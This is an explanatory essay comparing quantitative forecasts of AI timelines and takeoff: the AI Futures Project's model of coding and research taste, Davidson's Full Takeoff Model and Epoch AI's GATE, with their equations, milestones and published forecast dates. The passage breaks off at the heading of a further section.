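# Which capabilities an AI takeoff model should include, and how leaving some out changes the forecast dates

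## What it means for a forecast to include a capability

Forecasts of advanced AI usually have two parts, timelines and takeoff. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, such as the first AI system that can do all of a company's programming. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), and the word also refers to the speed of that transition. Some forecasters choose dates by judgement alone. Others build a quantitative model of how computing power, researchers' labour and the skill of AI systems affect one another. They assign a range of values to each relationship and run the model many times to get a spread of dates. The most detailed public model comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superintelligence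 arrives by the end of 2027.

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says which event it refers to. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that people in the late-2026 debate quote "timelines" to quite different events. The forecaster should also state any conditions the forecast depends on. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

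### Effective compute and the research loop

Most of these models measure capability on a single scale, effective compute. This is training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce an AI system, multiplied by software efficiency, which rises when better algorithms or data produce more skill from the same calculation. Suppose a developer finds an algorithm that reaches last year's test scores with half the compute, and also trains its next system on four times as much compute as its last one. Software efficiency has doubled and effective compute has grown eightfold. The approach is older than the AI Futures Project. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* had already described a framework in which AI capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and with work on better algorithms.

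A forecaster who uses one number for capability can date every milestone from it. To date the automation of coding, for example, the forecaster estimates how much effective compute it requires and how fast effective compute grows. But the number depends on the choice of test, because "the same ability for half the compute" means nothing until someone specifies how to measure ability. The AI Futures Project made this point itself in August 2026, and added that the idea of training compute as one quantity that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". It now shows its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate of benchmark scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, and assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. Two systems with equal scores may still differ, with one stronger at programming and the other at judging which experiment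 to run. A forecaster who thinks that difference matters has to track the skills separately.

The short takeoffs in these forecasts come from a software feedback loop. AI systems help a developer write code and choose experiments. The experiments yield better algorithms, which raise effective compute, so the next AI system is more capable and helps more. AI R&D uplift measures how much AI speeds up software progress. At an uplift of 5, a developer makes as much progress in one week with AI as in five weeks without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) focuses on software rather than chips because a developer can use a new algorithm almost at once, while a new chip design takes a long time to produce at scale.

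Each improvement is harder to find than the one before, which works against the loop. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave an extreme case in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If algorithms were already close to the limit of efficiency, an AI system might make today's research a million times faster and still make very little progress.

There is now some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)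 reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far to trust these findings.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project tracks AI progress with six milestones, four for AI research only and two for cognitive work in general. Several depend on research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. Two of the six measure how far a system has gone beyond the human range in units of the median-to-top jump, which is the gap in skill between a median professional and the best one.

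| Milestone | What the system must do | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI developer, with work going as fast as it would with human coders and no AI | 5% of the developer's compute |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | 5% of the developer's compute |
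| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Match the best human researcher's taste, and also meet the test for an AC, so that it can fully automate AI research | 1% of the developer's compute for research taste, 5% for coding |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Stand two median-to-top jumps above the best human AI researcher | The same as a SAR |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the test is to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
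| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Stand two median-to-top jumps above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, again across 95% of remote jobs | The same resources and three months |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human coders may still be of some use at that point. SC, which comes from *AI 2027*, is a much higher bar, because the system has to match an imaginary workforce of top coders who are 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The 2025 definition of SAR included the same two multiples, but the newer model dropped them. If a company's best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above its median researcher, a SIAR is 7.5 above the median.

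The rows list the milestones in the order the forecasters expect them, but the definitions do not require all of that order. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one, which would happen if coding were the last research skill that AI systems acquired. The definition of TED-AI also does not require a SIAR to exist first.

Subtracting one median date from another can also overstate the median time between them. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median for TED-AI was three years after his median for AC, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The time until AC and the time from AC to TED-AI both have a long tail of slow outcomes, so the median of their total is later than the sum of their medians. His dates have since become much earlier. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a SAR was likely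 in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, though Zvi put the chance somewhat below 50%.

### Requirements, inputs and outcomes

A capability can play three roles in a model. It can be a requirement for a system to count as, say, an Automated Coder. It can be an input that speeds up research once AI systems have it. Or it can be an outcome that the forecaster works out at the end from some other quantity, and that affects nothing earlier in the calculation.

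Coding is both a requirement for AC and an input, because better AI coders let a developer get experiments running sooner. Research taste is a requirement for SAR and also an input, because a developer that chooses better experiments gets more out of the same experiment compute (the computing power it spends on research experiments). The model's equations quantify both effects. General ability is an outcome. The AI Futures Project simulates how well AI systems do AI research, then translates the result into dates for TED-AI and ASI, though it warns that this translation is very rough.

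The role matters because it decides which way the forecast goes wrong when someone leaves the ability out. A milestone that requires several skills arrives with the last of them. If skill *i* arrives at date Tᵢ, the milestone arrives at

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

If a model dates automation to when the last required skill arrives, leaving out a skill can make the forecast earlier or leave it unchanged, but cannot make it later. Suppose that automating research requires coding skill, which arrives in 2028, research taste, which arrives in 2029, and the ability to learn on the job, which arrives in 2032. A model with only coding and taste gives 2029, three years too early. If learning on the job had arrived in 2027 instead, leaving it out would not have changed the date.

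Leaving out an input causes the opposite error, a forecast date that is too late. The time a step takes is the amount of work divided by the speed of the work, and a capability that AI systems could use to accelerate research increases that speed. In an example Lifland gave on AXRP, a step would take human researchers three years without AI help. If AI makes the work five times as fast, the step takes three-fifths of a year. A forecaster who left out AI's contribution would predict three years, which is more than two years too late.

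A model that leaves out research taste could therefore make both errors. It would forecast SAR too early by omitting a requirement, but too late by omitting something that speeds up progress. The net effect depends on the size of each error.

Leaving out a capability that is only an outcome of the research loop doesn't change any other date, but some outcomes are also requirements for later milestones. Legal reasoning does little to speed up AI research, so a model of the loop can ignore it, yet a system without it could hardly do 95% of remote jobs. A forecaster who infers the TED-AI date from research ability is implicitly assuming how far legal reasoning and similar skills lag behind. If they lag by more than that, the TED-AI date is too early, though the same model's SAR date may be sound.

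People who agree that AI systems lack an ability can still disagree about whether automating AI research requires it. When the AI Futures Project released its model, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, singled out two limitations of present AI systems as especially plausible: they do not keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data. He was not sure that automating AI research required overcoming either. He thought larger versions of existing systems might automate all or almost all of the work, and that the accelerated research would then soon start to produce the missing abilities. On that view, the abilities are outcomes of the faster research, and a timeline to SAR can safely omit them. Someone who thinks a researcher must be able to learn on the job will call them requirements and expect the same forecast to be too early.

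The same reasoning applies to things other than skills. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, because a scarce input can slow research. The model also leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could add computing power during takeoff. Partly for that reason, he raised his estimate of the chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years to 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

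The rule about direction holds only if everything else in the model stays the same, and often it does not. For its first Automated Coder (AC) forecasts, the AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Someone then had to decide what horizon an AC needs, and Kokotajlo wondered whether it was a month or a hundred years. A forecaster who picks a long horizon because the test misses some skills has already roughly accounted for those skills. Adding them as separate requirements would count them twice and make the forecast date too late.

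### Skills that arrive together

How much a longer list of requirements delays a milestone depends on whether the required skills tend to arrive together. Suppose a milestone needs three skills, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance that all three have arrived by then is 50% if they always arrive together, but 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) if they are independent. In the independent case, the milestone reaches a 50% chance only when each skill has about a 79% chance of having arrived, which could be years later.

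Real skills probably lie somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. If the three arrival dates follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance of having all three by 2030 is 25%. With six such skills it is about 14%, still higher than for three independent ones. The correlation between skills matters as much as the number a forecaster lists, so naming three more requirements does not by itself show that the date should move much.

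In models built on effective compute, skills already tend to arrive together. When effective compute grows faster than expected, every skill tied to it arrives sooner, and the arrival dates can vary independently only through uncertainty about the level each skill needs and how quickly it improves. The AI Futures Project also specifies that fast progress in coding tends to accompany fast progress in research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland had suggested that this might be because a great engineer and a great scientist may share the same habits of planning and of noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. In August 2026, early test results suggested to Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, that human-level taste was nearer than he had thought, and he took them as evidence that human-level coding was nearer too.

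METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate coding from taste. In the arithmetic above, that amounts to assuming that the two always arrive together. METR accepts that a more complex model can be more accurate, but finds such models more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand.

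## The view that coding and research taste are enough to model

The AI Futures Project keeps coding and taste separate because it expects AI systems to master them at different times and thinks the two speed up research by very different amounts. Researchers at an AI company think of possible improvements, build experiments to test them, run the experiments on the company's chips and decide what to try next. On AXRP, Lifland divided this work into research taste and coding, which covers implementing the experiments and building the infrastructure behind them.

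The authors expect AI systems to master coding first. With the settings Kokotajlo used in December 2025, AI makes coding about ten times as fast by May 2030, when AI systems have only the research taste of the median researcher at an AI company.

They also expect coding to speed up research less than taste does. A company with unlimited coders could build any experiment instantly, but it would have no more chips to run experiments on and no better idea of which ones to run. Lifland said that in the model, this would make research about 15 times faster. If researchers choose experiments that are five times as informative, the company makes five times as much progress with the same experiment compute. Taste has a limit too, but the model lets AI systems go far beyond the best human researcher before they reach it. So if there is a very fast takeoff, Lifland expects most of it to come from taste.

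### From coding tasks to experiments

A reader who had talked the model through with its authors wrote out its equations in the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the December announcement. They begin with the individual tasks that make up coding. As effective compute rises, AI systems become able to do a growing share of these tasks. The share follows a logistic curve, which climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Human coders and AI systems both contribute labour to task *i*:

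Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢAᵢ

Here Hᵢ is the human labour on the task, Aᵢ is the compute the company gives to AI coders for it, and ηᵢ is how much labour each unit of that compute provides. ηᵢ is zero until AI systems can do the task, and from then on it rises with effective compute. The model assigns people and compute to tasks in the most productive way, then combines all the tasks into total coding labour:

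L = (∫ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Economists often use this kind of formula for inputs that can partly replace one another. A negative ρ means they replace one another poorly, so even a huge amount of labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Suppose AI systems can do 90% of coding tasks and put a hundred times today's labour into each. If the human coders stayed on their current tasks, total coding labour would be only 3.2 times today's level, because the remaining 10% of tasks would limit the total. If all the human coders moved to those remaining tasks, each task would get ten times as much human labour, and the total would be about 30 times today's level.

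Halstead called this a standard technique but "not necessarily good". He would have preferred to model how engineers delegate work to AI agents and review the results, but the team did not work out that version in time.

Adding coders who work in parallel brings diminishing returns, so the model takes roughly the square root of L. A hundred times as much coding labour gets the work done ten times as fast. There are diminishing returns to experiment compute too, which the model raises to the power 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. It then combines the two into experiment throughput, X, which is roughly the number of experiments the company gets through:

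X = (αDᵠ + (1 − α)Mᵠ)^(1/q), with the exponent φ = q = −0.155

D is experiment compute and M is coding speed, both after the adjustment for diminishing returns, and α is the weight on compute. Because q is negative, the coding term shrinks towards zero as coding speed grows, and X approaches a ceiling of α^(1/q) × D. If today's values are all set to 1 and the ceiling is Lifland's 15, α is about 0.66. Experiment throughput then doubles when coding is 10 times as fast, and is 3.5 times as high when coding is 100 times as fast and 5.2 times as high when coding is 1,000 times as fast.

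In the example with 90% of tasks automated, the 30-fold rise in coding labour makes coding about 5.5 times as fast but raises experiment throughput by only 70%. An AI company could therefore automate most of its programming and still speed up its research by less than a factor of two.

The ceiling is one of the model's least certain numbers. The central guess for the speed-up from infinite coding labour is 15, but the 90% range runs from 2 to 201. The reader who wrote out the equations also doubted that the formula holds for extreme amounts of labour, because the estimates behind it are about human researchers. A superhuman researcher might learn to get the same result from a smaller experiment. Some of that gain could count as better taste, but any gain the model misses would make its predicted takeoffs too slow.

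### How AI taste spreads through a company

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at the company scores 1. In December 2025, Lifland's median estimate for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, was 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5 with these numbers. Estimates of the gap between top and median researchers are based mainly on surveys.

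AI systems move along the same scale. Each tenfold rise in effective compute lifts them by a fixed number of standard deviations, and since each standard deviation is a multiplication, taste rises as a power of effective compute:

T ∝ E^m

If *m* were 0.25, a 16-fold rise in effective compute would double an AI system's taste. This assumption lets taste keep rising after AI systems pass the best human. It is hard to check because, by the same formula, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as well as the median researcher, and no such researcher has been observed. The authors replied that the full model includes limits to taste, so its growth eventually slows, and that they regard the exponential as a good approximation within the human range.

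The company's taste is the average across its researchers, with AI systems replacing anyone they surpass. If five researchers have taste scores of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 3, the company's taste is 1.34. An AI system with a score of 0.7 replaces only the weakest researcher, which raises the average to just 1.38. At 1.5, the AI system does the work of four of the five, and the average is 1.8. Once it passes 3, it has replaced everyone, and any further improvement in AI taste raises the company's taste by the same proportion. Automating taste therefore has little effect in the early years of a simulation and a large effect later.

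A simple average probably underweights the best few researchers, who often set the direction for everyone else and whose taste may count for much more than their share of the headcount. If so, AI taste of middling quality would help less than the model implies, and more of the gain would come when AI systems matched the very best researchers. The authors agreed that they could replace the mean with something better but said they had not got to it in time. They also leave out the possibility that people and AI systems choose better experiments together than either would alone.

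### The loop back to effective compute

Taste and throughput combine by simple multiplication into research effort, R:

R = T × X

Twice the taste has the same effect as twice the experiments. Research effort then raises software efficiency, S, with diminishing returns:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Dividing both sides by S shows that software efficiency grows at the rate R/S^β, so the higher it already is, the more research effort the company needs to keep up the same percentage growth. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0.315, the value that appears to underlie Lifland's median case, a company needs about twice the research effort to sustain the same growth rate after software efficiency has risen tenfold. Lifland said on AXRP that the team estimates β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and fitting it to the historical record.

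The definition of effective compute closes the loop:

E = C × S

C is training compute. Higher effective compute lets AI systems do more coding tasks, makes them more efficient at the tasks they can already do, and improves their research taste. All three raise research effort, which raises S again.

The December model applied each software improvement immediately. In practice, a developer has to train a new AI system before a better algorithm makes its AI researchers smarter. The AI Futures Project started simulating that training run in August 2026, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

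The model also divides compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. A real company would presumably shift its chips to wherever they were most useful. Halstead found the best split hard to specify. If the goal were the highest effective compute at the end of a year, the company should use all its compute for experiments first and then switch entirely to training, which no company does.

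### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

These equations allow a taste-only singularity, in which AI R&D uplift doubles faster and faster through better taste alone. To find the condition for it, suppose that AI systems have already replaced all the researchers, and hold coding and compute fixed. X is then constant, effective compute rises only through software, and taste is proportional to S^m. Putting that into the equation for software efficiency gives

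growth rate of S ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m−β)

A taste-only singularity requires *m* > β, because only then does the growth rate rise as software improves. If *m* is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, and progress slows.

The same equation shows how strong the acceleration or slowdown is. For uplift to double, taste has to double, and for that software efficiency has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1−β/m). The next doubling of uplift therefore takes

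b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last one. The median calculation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), which matches this formula with β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. It gives about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. In the median case, then, there is no taste-only singularity.

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7. If the first doubling of uplift takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when *b* is 0.7 and nearly four years when *b* is 1.2. The authors attribute most of the change in *b* to how quickly AI taste improves. For the new model, they estimated that rate from how fast AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures, and it was slower than the old model had implied.

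The spread around the median matters more than the median. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, each doubling is faster than the last, and in 17% *b* is 0.7 or lower, which is at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share with a *b* below the *AI 2027* value rises to 35%, partly because the settings that make automation powerful before that milestone also make it powerful afterwards.

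The median case is also close to the threshold. Lifland's *m* would need to rise by only 27%, from 0.248 to 0.315, for the doublings to stop getting slower. In August 2026, an unpublished evaluation of research taste led him to raise his median for how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his median for the gap between a median and a top researcher from 3.7 to 4. In the equations, *m* is proportional to the first number and to the logarithm of the second. If β stayed at 0.315, the two changes together would lower *b* from about 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo's estimates were 3 and 4, and with the same β they would give a *b* of about 0.9, which is a taste-only singularity. This arithmetic is rough, since the authors may have different views of β, but it suggests that moderate disagreements about taste are enough to determine whether the central forecast speeds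 up or slows down.

Takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity, because compute and coding also improve. In Lifland's median case, research effort has to grow about 2.4-fold with each doubling of uplift to keep the pace steady. Taste supplies a factor of 2, so a further factor of 1.2 has to come from other inputs. If coding is no longer a constraint, about a third more experiment compute per doubling would be enough. A company that adds chips at that rate or faster would keep doubling its uplift at a steady or rising pace. This is why many simulations that fail the test m > β still reach superintelligence quickly.

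### Why the authors prefer taste to other measures

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses the returns to software research, *r*, rather than taste. After AI has automated the research, progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is smaller. *r* depends on how much harder improvements get to find, and on how much is lost as more researchers work in parallel and duplicate or obstruct one another's efforts. In the taste-only case, the ratio of *m* to β plays much the same role as *r*.

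The main disagreement is over how to measure improvements in AI systems. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project finds this unnatural because it expects the important gains to come from AI systems that make better decisions. In its own model, doubling the number of workers raises coding speed by about 40%, and raises the number of experiments by much less because chips are scarce. Doubling taste doubles research effort. A forecaster who measures progress in workers has to convert better judgement into a number of workers, and it is hard to say how many ordinary researchers equal one who always picks the right experiment.

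The AI Futures Project has similar reservations about forecasting from the whole economy. The simplest version extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of world output. In December 2025, the group estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It gave this extrapolation some weight, but earlier fast-growing technology sectors all eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AI that can do almost everything.

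Revenue is also a poor guide to the order of events. The authors focus on AI research because they think automating it could lead to very capable AI within months or a year, perhaps before most other industries have changed much. On that view, a measure of research skill should give advance warning of the takeoff, while an economy-wide measure would register it late.

The drawback is that far less data exists on taste. Data on revenue and algorithmic efficiency go back years, but Lifland told AXRP that the rate at which AI taste improves had hardly been studied in public. He also called it the most important input to whether takeoff will be very fast. The modelers reasonably chose the quantity they think matters most over ones that are easier to measure, but as a result the most consequential number in the model is among the least well supported.

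### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To date the start of takeoff, the model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. Until August 2026, this estimate came from METR's time horizon alone. Halstead explained the procedure in the discussion of the December model. The team first simulated progress with human researchers only, which turned the record of time horizon by release date into a record of time horizon by effective compute. They extended that curve until it reached the horizon an AC would need, and read off the effective compute. They then set the automation curve so that AI systems could do 100% of coding tasks at that level. Time horizon had no role after that point.

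This procedure involves two large judgements, the first of which is about the shape of the curve. If time horizon doubles with every fixed increase in the logarithm of effective compute, it grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Lifland gave 90% of his weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes a smaller increase than the last. He reasons that AI systems will eventually beat humans at coding tasks of any length, which would give them an infinite time horizon. He also thinks a system needs far fewer new skills to go from hundred-year to five-hundred-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks.

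The forecast depends heavily on how superexponential the growth is. If each doubling of the horizon takes 90% of the increase that the last one took, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the increase needed for the first doubling. At 99%, it takes a hundred times. Past data can't be used to tell which is right, because the two curves look alike early on. When Kokotajlo switched to pure exponential growth in December 2025 and kept his other settings, his model's AC date moved from 2029 to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, the exponential version gave 2030.

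The second judgement is the horizon an AC needs. In December, Kokotajlo's figure was three years and Lifland's was about 125. At a constant doubling time of five and a half months, the horizon would take about two and a half years to grow from three years to 125, though superexponential growth would shorten this. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that 125 years was far more than a company would need before coding stopped being its main constraint.

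In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged both weaknesses and added two further anchors for the AC date, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI assistance makes a company's software engineers. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because AI that doesn't help at all has an uplift of 1. A simplified version of the method needs only three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives an AC date of about May 2028.

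This anchor is appealing because people can more easily agree on how much uplift an AC would give than on whether an AC needs a horizon of one year or a hundred. The full model's median uplift is 32, for example, and using that instead of 20 adds less than four months to the forecast. The anchor's weakness is that today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average estimate was 4.

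The evidence for the growth rate is weaker still. It comes largely from comparing that April survey, about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an earlier one about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the figure was 1.25. Taken at face value, they imply that uplift minus 1 doubles every two months. But the earlier survey covered only the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and reported a median, while the later figure is a geometric mean. The authors lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five because colleagues he trusts thought progress was slower. His caution is sensible, but his estimate is still a judgement based on two surveys that aren't directly comparable.

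Revenue is the third anchor. The authors relate the annual revenue of the leading AI developer to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess what revenue the company would have when it first had an AC. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow and use a rate of five to seven times a year. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on profit margins and on how much of the company's compute serves customers.

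Each author weights the three anchors, giving the most weight to uplift. The three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the anchors are less independent than they look. The same people chose the settings for all three, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. All three also use the same projection of effective compute, so if compute grows more slowly than the authors expect, all three dates will be too early.

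As another check, Kokotajlo compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. By August 2026, the authors judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. An AC would arrive around mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

### The authors' published dates

The authors start from the model's forecast and adjust for what the model leaves out. In December 2025 the model's forecast for an AC was 2029 for Kokotajlo and late 2030 for Lifland, and both adjusted their own medians to later dates. The table lists their adjusted medians, except for November, when the authors named only the most likely year.

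| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in 2030, SAR in 2031 | AC in mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than April; SAR by about the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier than April |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

These medians come with wide ranges. In December, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by the middle of 2027 and a 10% chance that one would not arrive until after 2085. In his first forecast, published in August 2026, Halstead got a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 from the model, but he thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

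The dates for general ability are later. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland gave a median of 2035, or perhaps 2034, for TED-AI and about 2036 for ASI. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about 2030. In April, both moved their TED-AI dates forward by about a year and a half, making them earlier. Takeoff from AC to ASI took five years in the median simulation with Lifland's December settings. After allowing for what the model omits, Lifland estimated a median of two years and Kokotajlo one and a half.

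The April change came from evidence about coding. The AI Futures Project had new time-horizon results, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to four and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one. Sales of AI coding tools were also growing very fast.

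The November change came instead from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure, although in August they had judged it to be behind. METR's estimate covers the whole research process and does not separate the contribution of better coding from that of better taste, which have very different implications in this model for what happens next.

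## The view that models should track the share of tasks automated

Some forecasters model AI research as a whole, as METR does in its estimate of Anthropic's pace, rather than modeling particular skills. They divide AI research, and sometimes the entire economy, into many tasks and track the share that AI systems can do. In their models, more effective compute raises this share, and a higher share makes research faster. The AI Futures Project uses this method only for coding.

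### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He counts all cognitive work and weights each task by its economic value in 2020. He estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of this work to AI that could readily automate all of it. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the work and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson calls this period takeoff, but it ends when AI matches human professionals, which is short of superintelligence.

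The length of the period depends on how much more effective compute a developer needs to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and on how quickly developers increase their effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

He bases this range on several weak pieces of evidence, which disagree. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, making it about 100,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a gap of only 10-fold to 100-fold, but they put intelligence on a single scale. An AI system may be far better at some tasks than at others and so reach 20% early. The gap could exceed 100,000-fold if AI systems can learn the first tasks from examples lasting seconds but need examples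 lasting months for the rest. It could be small if automating part of a job is so awkward for companies that an AI system isn't useful until it is nearly good enough to do the whole job.

To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson first assumed that nobody used AI to do research. Effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross. A fuller simulation of human investment gave 12 years. When he let AI systems contribute to software, chip design and economic growth, the estimate fell to about five years.

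He then ran 10,000 simulations with different settings and discarded those that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap to about 2,000-fold. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

The forecast dates depended heavily on how much calculation it would take to train the 100% system with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson ran the model with two distributions for this number:

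| Result in 2023 | Median requirement of 10³⁶ operations | Median requirement of 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 100% automation by | Mid-2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance by | Early 2043 | Late 2033 |
| 90% chance by | 2100 or later | Late 2054 |
| Median time from 20% to 100% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

Some of the inputs behind these dates now look too slow. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years. He called this conservative and said that a more aggressive figure would bring the dates forward by two to five years, which would put the 2043 median between 2038 and 2041. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that software efficiency has improved about threefold a year in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and perhaps tenfold a year across all of development.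 Training compute has grown fourfold to fivefold a year. Even with the threefold figure, effective compute grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. At that rate, a developer would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years with no help from AI, compared with Davidson's eight. This checks only one part of the model and assumes that training compute can keep growing at the recent rate.

If the requirement for the 100% system stays fixed, a larger gap means that the 20% system arrives and starts speeding up research earlier. The 100% system then also arrives earlier, even though the period between the two is longer. Davidson estimated that counting the work of these weaker systems brought full automation forward by about six years.

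### How GATE differs

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also converts compute into a share of tasks automated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model take their estimate of the compute needed for full automation from Bio Anchors, an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on comparisons with the human brain, and that both use a gap between 20% and 100% automation.

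Davidson's model and GATE differ mainly in how investment grows. Davidson assumes that spending rises at one rate until AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and at a faster rate once the world has "woken up" to AI's value. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, to maximise the value of consumption over time. Automation raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more AI. Building capacity too quickly incurs extra costs, which limits how fast investment can grow.

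GATE is therefore better suited to studying how much investment would make economic sense, but its standard version assumes a planner who knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors don't, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to make them invest less. Users can turn on an optional setting that models investor uncertainty.

In GATE, training compute and the compute for running AI systems together determine which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each. The list of tasks is fixed, so new kinds of work do not appear. The model also does not distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones or routine tasks from unusual ones.

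### A model with eight parameters

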